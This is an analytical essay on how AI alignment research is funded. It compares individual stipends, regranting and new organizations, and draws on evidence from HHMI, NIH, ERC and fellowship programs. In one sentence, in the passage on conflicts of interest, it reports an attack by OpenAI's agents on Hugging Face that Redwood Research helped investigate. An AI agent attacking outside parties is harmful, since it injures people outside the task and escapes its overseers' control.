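Coefficient Giving gave the institute its first $10 million, almost four times what the LTFF awarded in 51 research stipends over sixteen months. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that the institute is still looking for other donors. The money should attract people who would never have left a professorship for a six-month grant. It will do less for someone like Wentworth, whose strength was bringing in ideas from biology and economics, unless the institute also hires people without a record in mathematics or a related theoretical field.

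The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano leads, also employs theorists. It is trying to develop a mathematical account of how neural networks produce their behavior, in case current alignment methods fail. It had only eight employees when The New York Times visited, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*. ARC invites people for one to three months and expects to offer full-time jobs to between a third and half of them. It can sponsor visas and is exempt from the annual limit on H-1Bs, which helps foreign theorists who couldn't move to the United States on a stipend.

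Smaller programs offer some positions between a stipend and a permanent job. Alex Altair was an independent researcher when he spoke to Transformer about choosing people for Dovetail, his new team studying the theory of agents. Dovetail has since received a British government grant and advertised ten-week fellowships open only to people based in the UK. PrincInt, an AI safety research organization, advertised two-year mathematics posts at Toronto's Fields Institute for 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. In US dollars, that is close to the LTFF's median yearly rate, and the posts last four times as long as a six-month grant.

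Iliad's *PIBBSS research residency 2026* comes closest to the old arrangement. Over six weeks, it helps residents write proposals to funders for 6 to 24 months of independent funding. It is mainly for academics moving into alignment, so its residents are likely to have more training than many recipients of the first LTFF stipends.

Theorists also face competition from AI. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes Tsimerman as "quite confident" that AI will very soon far surpass professional mathematicians at their current work. Many of the other mathematicians interviewed expected AI to keep helping them instead, at least in the near future. Astral Codex Ten nevertheless recommended the new institute's work as "un-automatable".

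An AI system that can prove hard theorems could also prove theorems about alignment, and a proof checker could confirm the proofs. Choosing what to prove is harder to automate, because a proof checker can't verify that a formal definition of safe behavior matches what people want. A person with a stipend can still work on that question, but they will need experienced critics as much as the first independent researchers did.

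## What earlier funding of individuals in other fields shows

Foundations paid people to pursue their own ideas long before alignment stipends existed. The impressive lists of winners that most of these programs publish can't show how much the money helped, because the programs looked for people who were likely to succeed anyway. The best attempt to separate the effect of funding from the effect of selection comes from biomedical research in the United States.

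### Four programs for individuals

| | Guggenheim Fellowship | MacArthur Fellowship | Thiel Fellowship | Emergent Ventures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1925 | 1981 | 2011 | 2018 |
| How it selects | Application and peer review | Anonymous nominators and a committee | Application | Short application, mostly judged by one person |
| Money | Typically $30,000 to $45,000 | $800,000 over five years | $200,000 over two years | No fixed amount, mostly small |
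| People funded | 223 in 2026 | Usually 20 to 30 a year | Usually 20 to 30 a year | Hundreds so far |
| Without an institution | About a third | Apparently unpublished | Nearly all, since fellows leave or skip college | Apparently unpublished |
| Supervision | Little | None | Optional advice | Little |

The Guggenheim Foundation, which supports scholars and artists, chose its 2026 fellows from nearly 5,000 applicants, a success rate of about 4.5 percent, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Guggenheim Fellows* (2026). Fellowships last at least six months and typically a year, according to Reed College's *John Simon Guggenheim Fellowships*. The foundation keeps individual award amounts private, but Alexander Gray Associates' *Guggenheim Announces 2025 Fellowship Recipients* (2025), a press report that the gallery reposted, gives the usual range. The Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) median research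 stipend of $32,000 falls within that range.

A Guggenheim fellowship pays for a professor's time away from teaching, and the professor has a salary to return to afterwards. More than a third of the 2025 fellows had no full-time university post, but the Guggenheim Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Guggenheim Fellows* (2025) lists a university for every fellow in mathematics, computer science, physics, chemistry and biology. Most of the fellows without one were artists, writers, performers or filmmakers. The program is therefore a weak precedent for paying independent scientists, although it is a good one for paying independent novelists.

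According to longform.social, Dominique Baker and Christopher Bennett studied nearly 30,000 fellowships from six programs in the arts, humanities and social sciences, including the Guggenheim. They write in RealClearBooks' *Who Gets Guggenheims?* (2026) that most recipients work at a small group of prominent universities. This suggests that open applications and peer review do little to bring in outsiders. It doesn't prove that the panels chose badly, because those universities employ many strong scholars.

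Nobody can apply for a MacArthur Fellowship, and fellows don't have to propose a project or report on what they did with the money. A review that the foundation commissioned in 2012 and 2013 relied heavily on fellows' own accounts, which probably favor the program because it gave them several hundred thousand dollars without conditions.

The Thiel Fellowship, which the investor Peter Thiel created, pays young people to build something instead of going to college, and most start companies. Chris Olah, an early fellow, later co-founded Anthropic and became a leading interpretability researcher. His fellowship resembles a successful alignment stipend, since he was young, had no degree and chose his own work. But someone with his ability might have done just as well without it, and no one seems to have done a controlled comparison of fellows with rejected finalists.

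The economist Tyler Cowen runs Emergent Ventures from George Mason University and makes most of its decisions himself. It funds many students and teenagers, often before they have achieved much. Of the four programs, it is the most like a Manifund regrantor. It too lacks an outside evaluation of its results.

### The Howard Hughes study

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's biomedical funder, mostly pays for specific projects. Its standard grant, the R01, typically comes up for renewal after three to five years, and a scientist who fails to renew it loses the funding.

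The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, appoints scientists as "investigators" and lets them change projects whenever they like. In the period the economists studied, the first term lasted three, five or seven years, depending on the scientist's academic rank. HHMI's first review was lenient, and its second was much more demanding. Scientists it dropped got two more years of funding while they looked for other support.

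The study tested a theory by Gustavo Manso, one of the three economists. He argued that people try new ideas when a funder tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives them good feedback along the way. If he was right, HHMI's investigators should have had more big successes than similar scientists on NIH grants, but also more failures.

The sample was 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The economists had no data on the runners-up, so they compared the investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. Before their appointment, the investigators already had an average of 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1 percent for their year, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners.

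To make the comparison fairer, the economists estimated each scientist's probability *p* of an HHMI appointment from information such as gender, type of laboratory, NIH funding and the number of highly cited papers published as head of a lab. They dropped four investigators whose records were too good for anyone to match, and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. That left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

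They then gave each prize winner a weight proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*), so a winner with a 50 percent chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10 percent chance. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date. This removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups.

The table converts the study's published estimates into percentages. Each figure is either how much more HHMI investigators published than the comparison group or how much more their output rose.

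| Papers | Simple comparison | Change over time, unweighted | Change over time, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 19% | 39% |
| Most-cited 25 percent | 67% | 24% | 31% |
| Most-cited 5 percent | 108% | 34% | 55% |
| Most-cited 1 percent | 162% | 44% | 97% |

The economists preferred the estimates in the last column. In every column, the effect is largest for the most-cited papers, as Manso's theory would suggest. But the best-known result, a near doubling of papers in the top 1 percent, is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 23 to 215 percent for the increase.

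Azoulay and colleagues also compared each scientist's papers with that scientist's own earlier work. HHMI's investigators had 35 to 43 percent more papers that did better than their previous best than the prize winners had, and 31 to 37 percent more that did worse than their previous worst. The economists thought the extra failures were hard to explain if HHMI had simply picked brilliant people and taken credit for their work. However, under the same weightings the investigators published about 25 percent more papers in total, so most of the extra failures may reflect their larger output.

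The evidence that the investigators moved to new topics is consistent but modest. Indexers label life science papers with standard keywords, and those on the investigators' papers were about 3 percent newer, a difference of roughly seven months when the average keyword was 23 years old. The investigators also reused about 10 percent fewer of their old keywords after their appointment, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

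### What the study leaves open

The weighting can only correct for differences the economists could measure. HHMI's judges read candidates' plans and assessed them in depth, so they may have recognized promise that didn't yet show in citations. The economists acknowledged this but argued that the prize committees worked in much the same way. However, those committees had judged people several years earlier in their careers, when there was less evidence to assess.

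Nintil, a blog that covers how science works, doubts that any statistical correction could make the groups comparable. The most successful HHMI investigator had 144 papers in the top 1 percent, while the most successful of the 393 prize winners had 38. Nintil also calculates that the investigators averaged 2.28 times as many such papers as the prize winners before their appointment and 2.65 times as many over their whole careers. The career figure understates the change because it includes the early papers. Counting only papers from after the appointment, the ratio is about 3.0, so the gap widened, though the cause can't be determined from the raw figures.

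HHMI also gave its investigators generous research budgets. Azoulay and colleagues could not tell whether the program raised productivity or only output, and wrote that the investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. They did not recommend that NIH copy HHMI. HHMI's feedback took up a lot of eminent scientists' time, and Azoulay and colleagues thought the quality of that feedback might fall if the program grew much larger.

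### Later evidence on funding people

NIH has also tried funding people through its Pioneer Award, which gives a scientist five years of support on the basis of a short research plan. *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award (NDPA) Program* (Wilson, Jonas and colleagues) used citations and expert reviews to assess the awards from 2004 to 2006. The winners did at least as well as unsuccessful finalists and similar scientists with R01 grants.

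That is encouraging, but the Pioneers had more money. According to NIH, the 35 awards cost $87.5 million, or $2.5 million each, about twice the combined budget of a matched set of R01 grants. The same amount would have paid for 64 to 100 ordinary R01s.

A cheaper NIH program, known as MIRA, supports a scientist's overall research instead of a single project. The Good Science Project, which studies how governments fund research, reports unpublished NIH data from 2022 in which MIRA scientists had slightly higher productivity and citations than comparable scientists with R01 project grants. Scientists accepted an expected 12 percent cut in funding in exchange for a longer term and fewer applications. If an alignment researcher on $60,000 a year would make the same trade, a funder could offer $52,800 a year, guaranteed for several years.

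The European Research Council (ERC) gives winners up to five years of generous support. It judges both the researcher and the proposed project, so its grants are only a partial test of funding people. *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) used data on everyone who applied from 2007 to 2013. It compared applicants ranked just above the cutoff with those just below it, following them for up to nine years, and found that winning had no statistically significant effect on the quantity or quality of their publications.

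This method handles selection much better than the HHMI study, because people on either side of a cutoff should be very similar. But it only measures the effect on borderline winners, many of whom probably had a university salary and other grants to apply for. IZA's *Does winning an ERC grant improve scientific productivity in the long run?* (2023) summarizes the same research as finding gains only for top-ranked winners in certain fields. An evaluation of applicants close to the LTFF's funding bar would also measure only the effect on borderline cases.

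Long grants don't necessarily make people bolder either. *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022), a post on Cowen's co-written blog, Marginal Revolution, quotes a study that found the European Research Council (ERC) was less likely to choose applicants with a history of risky research, even those who had produced very highly cited papers. Established winners took no more risks after getting the grant. Early-career winners did, but only compared with applicants the ERC had rejected at the second stage.

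In economics, too, younger researchers benefited more from project grants. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, a 2020 study of Swiss grants, cites Ashish Arora and Alfonso Gambardella, who found that grants from the US National Science Foundation helped younger economists publish in highly ranked journals. They found no significant effect for economists 5 to 15 years past their PhD.

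### How far the precedents fit alignment grants

An individual alignment grant has something in common with each of these programs, but none of them matches it closely.

| Feature of alignment grants | Closest precedent | What to expect from its record |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can often change direction | HHMI | More new topics, with more failures as well as more successes |
| Most recipients are early in their careers | National Science Foundation grants to young economists | A larger effect than on established researchers |
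| Terms of about six months | The shortest Guggenheims | Time to finish a project, but probably not to build a new field |
| Renewal soon depends on results | NIH project grants | Safer choices of topic |
| One or a few people decide | Emergent Ventures | Fast decisions, with unknown average quality |
| Little supervision | MacArthur | Unknown for beginners, since MacArthur chooses people with proven ability |
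| No employer or university | Thiel, and the Guggenheim's artists | Some striking successes and an unknown number of failures |

HHMI combined freedom with long terms, large budgets and detailed criticism from eminent scientists. The HHMI study can't show which of these mattered, though people sometimes use it to argue for funding promising individuals and leaving them alone. Alignment funders mostly copied the freedom. The study uses the three-year R01 as its example of a short, unforgiving grant, but an alignment researcher whose next application is due after four months has even less time to recover from a failed idea.

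Timing is the biggest reason not to expect similar results. HHMI's investigators did no better than the weighted comparison group for three years after their appointment, and began to do better only after four or five. Alignment researchers who work with theory or small models may get results sooner than biologists who breed mice. But if the benefits of freedom take even a quarter as long to appear in alignment, that is about a year, twice the length of a six-month grant, and most grantees would run out of money first.

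The people funded were also very different. An HHMI investigator typically led 10 to 25 students, postdocs and technicians at a university and already had an independent research record. HHMI chose fewer than 3 percent of 675 eligible applicants in its 2018 competition, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter*. The LTFF accepted 19 percent even when money was tight. Acceptance rates depend on who applies, but an alignment funder has little reason to expect its average grantee to perform like someone HHMI selected.

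The evidence on career stage is more favorable to alignment funders. A modest grant can determine whether a young person does research at all, while a professor who loses a grant usually still has a job. It is therefore plausible that grants to young researchers have a large effect per dollar.

Alignment funders could cheaply adopt a shorter version of HHMI's notice period. HHMI's two extra years would be far too generous for a six-month grant, but two extra months at $60,000 a year would cost $10,000. A fund that declined to renew 20 people a year would spend $200,000, about the price of seven six-month stipends. Those 20 people could look for a job without living on savings, and grantees who knew they would get the extra two months might also attempt harder projects.

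Longer terms are more expensive, and a model by Eeva Vilkkumaa and colleagues, which Nintil describes, offers a serious argument against them. In the model, a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. Suppose a funder has $420,000 and pays each researcher $60,000 a year. It could support one researcher for seven years, or 14 for six months each. It could also try seven researchers for six months, then spend the remaining $210,000 on supporting the best one for another three and a half years.

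The last option looks like a good compromise, and it is roughly how alignment funding would work if funders reliably gave their best grantees long renewals. But Nintil points out that the model assumes a fixed set of projects. Researchers who expect to be judged after six months will propose work that looks good by then, so the funder may never see the most ambitious projects. Mario Capecchi, whose story opens the HHMI study, pursued an ambitious project despite the risk to his funding. In 1980, NIH's reviewers advised him to drop his plan to alter specific genes in mammals. He put almost all his effort into it, had strong evidence within four years and later shared a Nobel Prize. He wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if the results had come too late.

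Funders who want to make longer commitments to beginners need better information than an application provides. Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural science program for more than 20 years, thought written references were rarely frank because referees assumed that everyone else was exaggerating. His staff visited candidates in their laboratories and got to know shrewd scientists who would speak honestly about younger colleagues. In alignment, mentors who act as regrantors come closest to this. However, Weaver's method takes a lot of time and favors people already known to the scientists a funder consults. He also advised rejecting any candidate whose excellence was in doubt, a rule that would have excluded many of the people the LTFF supported.

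## Whether funders should back people or organizations

With $2 million, a funder could pay about 60 people the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) median research stipend or start one organization. Grantmakers have disagreed about this choice for years. The better choice depends partly on how much money a funder has and how many people it has to allocate that money.

### The argument for paying individuals

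Linchuan Zhang argued for funding individuals in his late 2024 appeal for donations to the LTFF. He wrote that most large funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to be in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions. A researcher who needed $40,000 to live on was therefore asking for less than most large funders would grant. He thought the LTFF was the obvious place to apply for much technical research, and sometimes the only one.

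Oliver Habryka had given a similar explanation in December 2020, when the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) took questions from the public. Asked why all but one of the fund's November grants had gone to individuals, he replied that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000, and that many donors avoided individuals because such gifts weren't tax-deductible. He also thought the managers were better at judging people and small teams than organizations. Without Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he said, the LTFF would give much more of its money to established organizations. He was mainly filling a gap left by other funders, though he also thought the research suited people working alone or in small teams.

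That gap has since narrowed in funders' stated terms. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for research proposals covered requests as small as credits for running AI models. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* is open to individuals, typically pays between $10,000 and just over $300,000, and has no fixed minimum. But *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the organizers' announcement of a 2026 round, reported that smaller grants still got the least attention from existing funders. The LTFF's closure also removed the best-known source of smaller grants.

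Zhang also wanted to support critics outside AI companies, and noted that most other big funders had real or perceived conflicts of interest, such as investments in AI companies or friendships with their leaders. These conflicts are a good reason to fund outsiders, who can work in organizations as well as alone. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit, to help investigate its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI would probably not have asked someone on a six-month stipend. An individual is better placed to argue that a popular research direction is mistaken, which takes knowledge and time but no company's cooperation.

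Funding individuals is also cheap. Zhang calculated that $1 million bought about ten years of one person's work at a typical stipend of $100,000 a year. The fund could split that money evenly between five to ten people in training or changing careers and two to five established researchers. He thought this was arguably too little for the fund's goals. The same money would have bought nearly 17 years of work at the LTFF's median rate for research stipends in 2022 and early 2023, which was about $60,000 a year.

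Manifund argues that funders can find future founders by making small early grants. Its regrantors funded Robert Long and the team that became Timaeus before either had an organization. They also gave $38,000 to ChinaTalk, then a part-time publication with a budget of $35,000 a year. The money let its founder spend less time on paid consulting, and ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff.

These examples support funding organizations almost as well, since most of the results came after the recipients had built one. Early grants to organizations have had similar successes. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) repeats an account by the head of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) of its first grant to what became the MATS training program. The funder gave $250,000 in 2019, when the program was a student side project, and the first cohort had only five fellows.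 In all these cases someone gave money early, which seems to matter more than whether the recipient was legally a person or a project.

### The argument for building organizations

Marius Hobbhahn made the opposite case in 2023, soon after he started Apollo Research. He admitted he was biased, and thought that in normal circumstances it was usually wiser to join an existing organization than to start one. But he believed that talent was going to waste in AI safety, and that someone could probably staff a handful of new organizations from Apollo's applicants alone.

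Hobbhahn guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The low figure includes only people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the high one includes those who could do so within half a year with decent mentors. He had no solid method and based the estimate on his own hiring and on the people he had seen other programs reject.

He considered independent research a temporary solution for a small number of people. He wrote that almost anyone with a family or a career would refuse the risk, including experienced engineers at technology companies who would happily take a job at a safety organization. In his experience, women were more reluctant than men to work independently, so relying on stipends could worsen the field's gender balance. He called this evidence anecdotal, and funders don't seem to have published figures that would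 test it.

His point about risk is persuasive, but a new organization only partly solves the problem. If it has one year's funding, its employees get colleagues and perhaps health insurance, but their jobs may last little longer than a stipend. An engineer with a mortgage would probably want it to have at least two or three years of funding.

Hobbhahn also thought that people got more done in a team and enjoyed their work more. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund had disagreed about this in their 2020 question session. One had a hunch that most independent researchers were less productive than they would be at an organization, and so held them to a slightly higher standard. This manager said that some colleagues believed the reverse, because universities and companies reward the wrong things. Adam Gleave wanted a compelling case that no organization would be a good home for the applicant.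 None of them offered data to support their views.

The managers also drew different conclusions from the shortage of jobs. Asya Bergal agreed with a questioner that entry-level jobs were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence of someone's ability, and she saw this as a reason to fund independent work. Gleave instead wanted to help organizations grow faster, which was close to Hobbhahn's later position. But Gleave also explained that some good people would still need stipends, because employers avoid risky hires when firing people hurts morale, whereas a funder can pay an unusual candidate for a while so they can build a body of work.

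Hobbhahn suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year of research, covering salaries, computing power, food, equipment and an office. He thought little would be lost even if more than half of the new organizations failed, because many of their employees would otherwise not have worked on safety, and some might have joined teams making AI more capable. They could also move to another safety organization afterwards.

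A funder would lose the money it gave to groups that failed. A group of five costs $1 million at $200,000 per person. If 60 percent of such groups fail, each success costs $2.5 million on average, or about 78 median LTFF stipends. This was a serious objection to funding groups in 2023, when the LTFF had less than $1 million left, but it is weaker for a funder that can't find enough good projects.

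Hobbhahn also answered the objection that most useful research comes from a few exceptional people who already have jobs. He replied that nobody can reliably predict who those people will be, and that they achieve more with a team. His first reply supports stipends at least as well as organizations, because a funder that can't tell who will succeed has good reason to make many small grants. His second is a better reason to fund organizations, but it only applies once someone has found the exceptional person.

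### What an evaluator's hour can move

Small grants take a lot of evaluators' time per dollar. The table below uses the LTFF's average grant of $37,000 from January 2022 to April 2023 and a $2 million grant to a new organization. The hours are assumptions and include time spent on rejected applications. At the LTFF's later acceptance rate of 19 percent, 20 hours per grant would allow about four hours per application.

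| | Small grants | New organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Size of grant | $37,000 | $2 million |
| Evaluator's time per grant | 20 hours | 200 hours |
| Money moved per hour | $1,850 | $10,000 |
| Money moved in 1,500 hours, about a year's work | $2.8 million | $15 million |

A funder with $2 million and one evaluator can easily spend the money on either individuals or organizations, so it should choose whichever does the most good per dollar. If it has $15 million and still only one evaluator, small grants to individuals would leave more than $12 million unspent, so it might do better with organizations even if it thinks individuals are better value.

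Suppose the funder can keep unspent money for later, when each dollar will do one unit of good, and that a dollar given to an organization now does 1.2 units, a gain of 0.2. An hour spent on grants to organizations then gains 10,000 × 0.2, or 2,000 units. For an hour spent on small grants to individuals to gain as much, each dollar must gain 2,000 ÷ 1,850, or about 1.1 units. Each dollar given to individuals would therefore have to do about 2.1 units of good, compared with 1.2 for organizations.

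Evaluators seem to be scarce. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide did the main work of investigating AI safety grants. He spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. At Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or delayed too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

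He expected these evaluators to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. If each spent 1,500 hours on grants, each would have to allocate between $11,000 and $22,000 an hour. Giving away $1 billion in $37,000 grants would require about 27,000 grants and, on the table's assumptions, 360 evaluators. The field has far fewer than 27,000 researchers to pay.

This argument favors large grants, but they need more supervision. Habryka said in 2020 that the LTFF lacked the capacity to check an organization's results well enough to justify giving it $1 million a year, or even $500,000. Supporting three organizations at $500,000 each would also have used almost the whole budget. If oversight of a new organization takes another 200 hours, the figure falls from $10,000 an hour to $5,000, still well above that for small grants.

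Regranting changes how much money a foundation's staff can distribute per hour, because they evaluate the regrantor instead of every researcher. If they spend 20 hours choosing and supervising a regrantor with a $200,000 budget, they distribute $10,000 an hour, as much as with a new organization. If they spend the same time on one with a $50,000 budget, they distribute only $2,500 an hour. Manifund hoped to offer both budgets in 2026, with $200,000 each for 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each for 20 others.

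Regranting also takes up the regrantors' own time. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. If each spent five hours a month on grantmaking, the minimum Manifund prefers, they gave away about $2,600 per hour of work, not much more than in the small-grant example. However, most of them had other jobs and would not have become full-time grantmakers. Manifund also argues that the first $100,000 many people grant will do more good than the last $100,000 a professional grants, because new grantmakers start with the best opportunities among people they know. That is plausible for the first few grants, but probably less so once a regrantor has funded the people they know best.

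### The expected money and Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Its largest grants went to organizations, such as Resolution, and it planned to give Redwood more than $70 million over two years. It named staff time as the main limit on its impact.

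Grantmakers expect much more money from people who own shares in AI companies. Stan reports a projection by Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That figure covers every cause, not just AI safety, and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that philanthropists had spent less than $5 billion on AI safety in total by mid-2026. It says the field could soon receive that much every year if another forecast is right.

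Coefficient Giving wants new organizations to be ready for this money. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that also pays a bounty for successful referrals and uses scouts to look for talent. The program's FAQ lists three grant sizes.

| Stage | Grant | Usual period | Legal status needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed, to develop an idea and a team | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | None |
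| Seed, to launch and grow | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | A legal entity, or readiness to set one up quickly, or a fiscal sponsor |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Not stated | Not stated |

Project Tailwind's pre-seed grants are partly a way to back people. Individuals can apply without an organization, and founders whose ideas are working can ask for seed money after three months. But the smallest grant is about six times the LTFF's median research stipend, and the founder is supposed to use it to build something larger, so a mathematician who wants to spend two years alone on a theory would be a poor match.

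The program also discourages some would-be founders. Coefficient Giving tells people who can't commit considerable time over several years to consider a job instead. It urges the rest to talk to anyone already working on the problem. It will also consider proposals for a new team inside an existing organization. It doesn't promise to answer every applicant.

If much of the field's money comes from AI companies' shares, a fall in their price could leave both individuals and organizations short of funds. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. An organization with three years of funding could probably survive a bad year, but a researcher whose stipend ended that year would have much more trouble.

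### Small teams, employment and longer grants

Hobbhahn recommended that founders who do not start with a full organization work in a group of two to five for about six months, with funding for independent research, before deciding whether to continue. This gives them colleagues and early criticism, and lets the funder see whether they work well together. If they decide to stop, there is no organization with staff and a lease to close. For most people with a promising idea and no experience of running anything, this seems a better first step than either a long solo grant or a $2 million organization.

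A fiscal sponsor can also employ the people working on a project, under an arrangement called "Model A" in which the project legally belongs to the sponsor. In the discussion with the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, a board member of IGDORE, a virtual research institute, recommended a similar arrangement. Such institutes let researchers apply for academic grants while working independently, usually charge less than a university, and can formally employ them.

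Another participant had worked out his own costs in the United States and expected to lose money by joining an institute. Suppose a funder provides $60,000 for a year. If a sponsor keeps 7 percent and pays the employer's payroll tax out of the rest, the researcher has about $47,900 left after their own payroll tax but before income tax. A self-employed researcher would have about $51,500. The $3,600 difference may be worth paying for access to a group health plan, someone to handle taxes, and a payslip to show a mortgage lender. However, the researcher can still lose the job when the grant ends.

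Multi-year personal grants deal with that problem directly, and they save evaluators' time. Six consecutive $37,000 grants over three years would take 120 hours to evaluate, at 20 hours each. A single $222,000 grant for the same period might take 40 hours, raising the amount granted per hour of evaluation from $1,850 to $5,550. Longer terms may also allow more ambitious work, since the Howard Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years.

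A funder that commits three years of pay to one researcher risks choosing someone unsuited to the work. It could limit this risk by paying for one year, then guaranteeing two more if an outside expert judges the first year's work good enough. This arrangement suits people who have already shown they can work alone, but most first-time applicants haven't.

In 2020, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund was asked how to spend $1 billion without giving it to other grantmakers. The manager would have given at least $10 million each to the 20 people doing the best work on the long-term future, so that each could "build an exoskeleton around them". Although these would begin as personal grants, much of the money would presumably pay for assistants, colleagues and an office, so several recipients would end up running organizations.

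### What would settle the choice

The most important unknown is how much more people achieve in a team than alone. Hobbhahn's starter package costs between one and three times as much per person as Zhang's typical stipend, or roughly two to five times as much as the LTFF's median rate. Some of that money pays for computing, which a lone researcher running experiments would need too. But a team doing theoretical work at the top of that range would have to make each member three to five times as productive to justify the cost. That is possible for a beginner who would otherwise waste a year, but doubtful for someone like John Wentworth, who already had his own research agenda.

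The supply of founders is also uncertain. Hobbhahn wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years. Gleave had thought most organizations could grow 10 to 30 percent a year, which would make tenfold growth take 9 to 24 years. Some have since grown much faster. Anthropic's alignment science team was reportedly tripling every year in early 2026, a rate that would produce tenfold growth in about two years. New organizations are less necessary if other employers can keep up that pace without neglecting their recruits.

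New organizations also need people able to lead them. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its funding, but that his team had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. In an online discussion soon after FTX's collapse, one researcher doubted that people working alone could become senior without learning from experienced colleagues. Another guessed that the best junior researchers would be ready to lead teams after a year or two of independent research. If that is right, stipends help train future founders, and cutting them would eventually leave programs like Tailwind with fewer good applicants.

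Evaluators' time matters less if funders can make small grants quickly. A $37,000 grant that took 3.7 hours to evaluate would also move $10,000 per hour of evaluation. A mentor who has supervised someone for three months might need no longer than that, while a foundation employee starting from an application form probably would. A large funder will therefore usually do better to give regrantors money for individuals than to evaluate each person itself. Large funders are getting faster, though. Coefficient Giving now usually requires active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and it approved $10 million for the Mathematical AI Safety Institute 12 days after the first conversation.

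The value of dissent is the hardest to estimate. An organization can afford lawyers and specialists, and it can publish criticism under its own name so that no single employee takes all the blame. But it may hold back criticism to protect its access to AI companies or its relationship with its largest donor. Someone on a personal grant has fewer colleagues to protect, but may hope for a job at the company they are criticizing. A funder that wants dissent should therefore support both individuals and organizations, make grants long enough for them to keep working after reaching an unpopular conclusion, and raise the money from donors whose wealth doesn't depend on AI companies.
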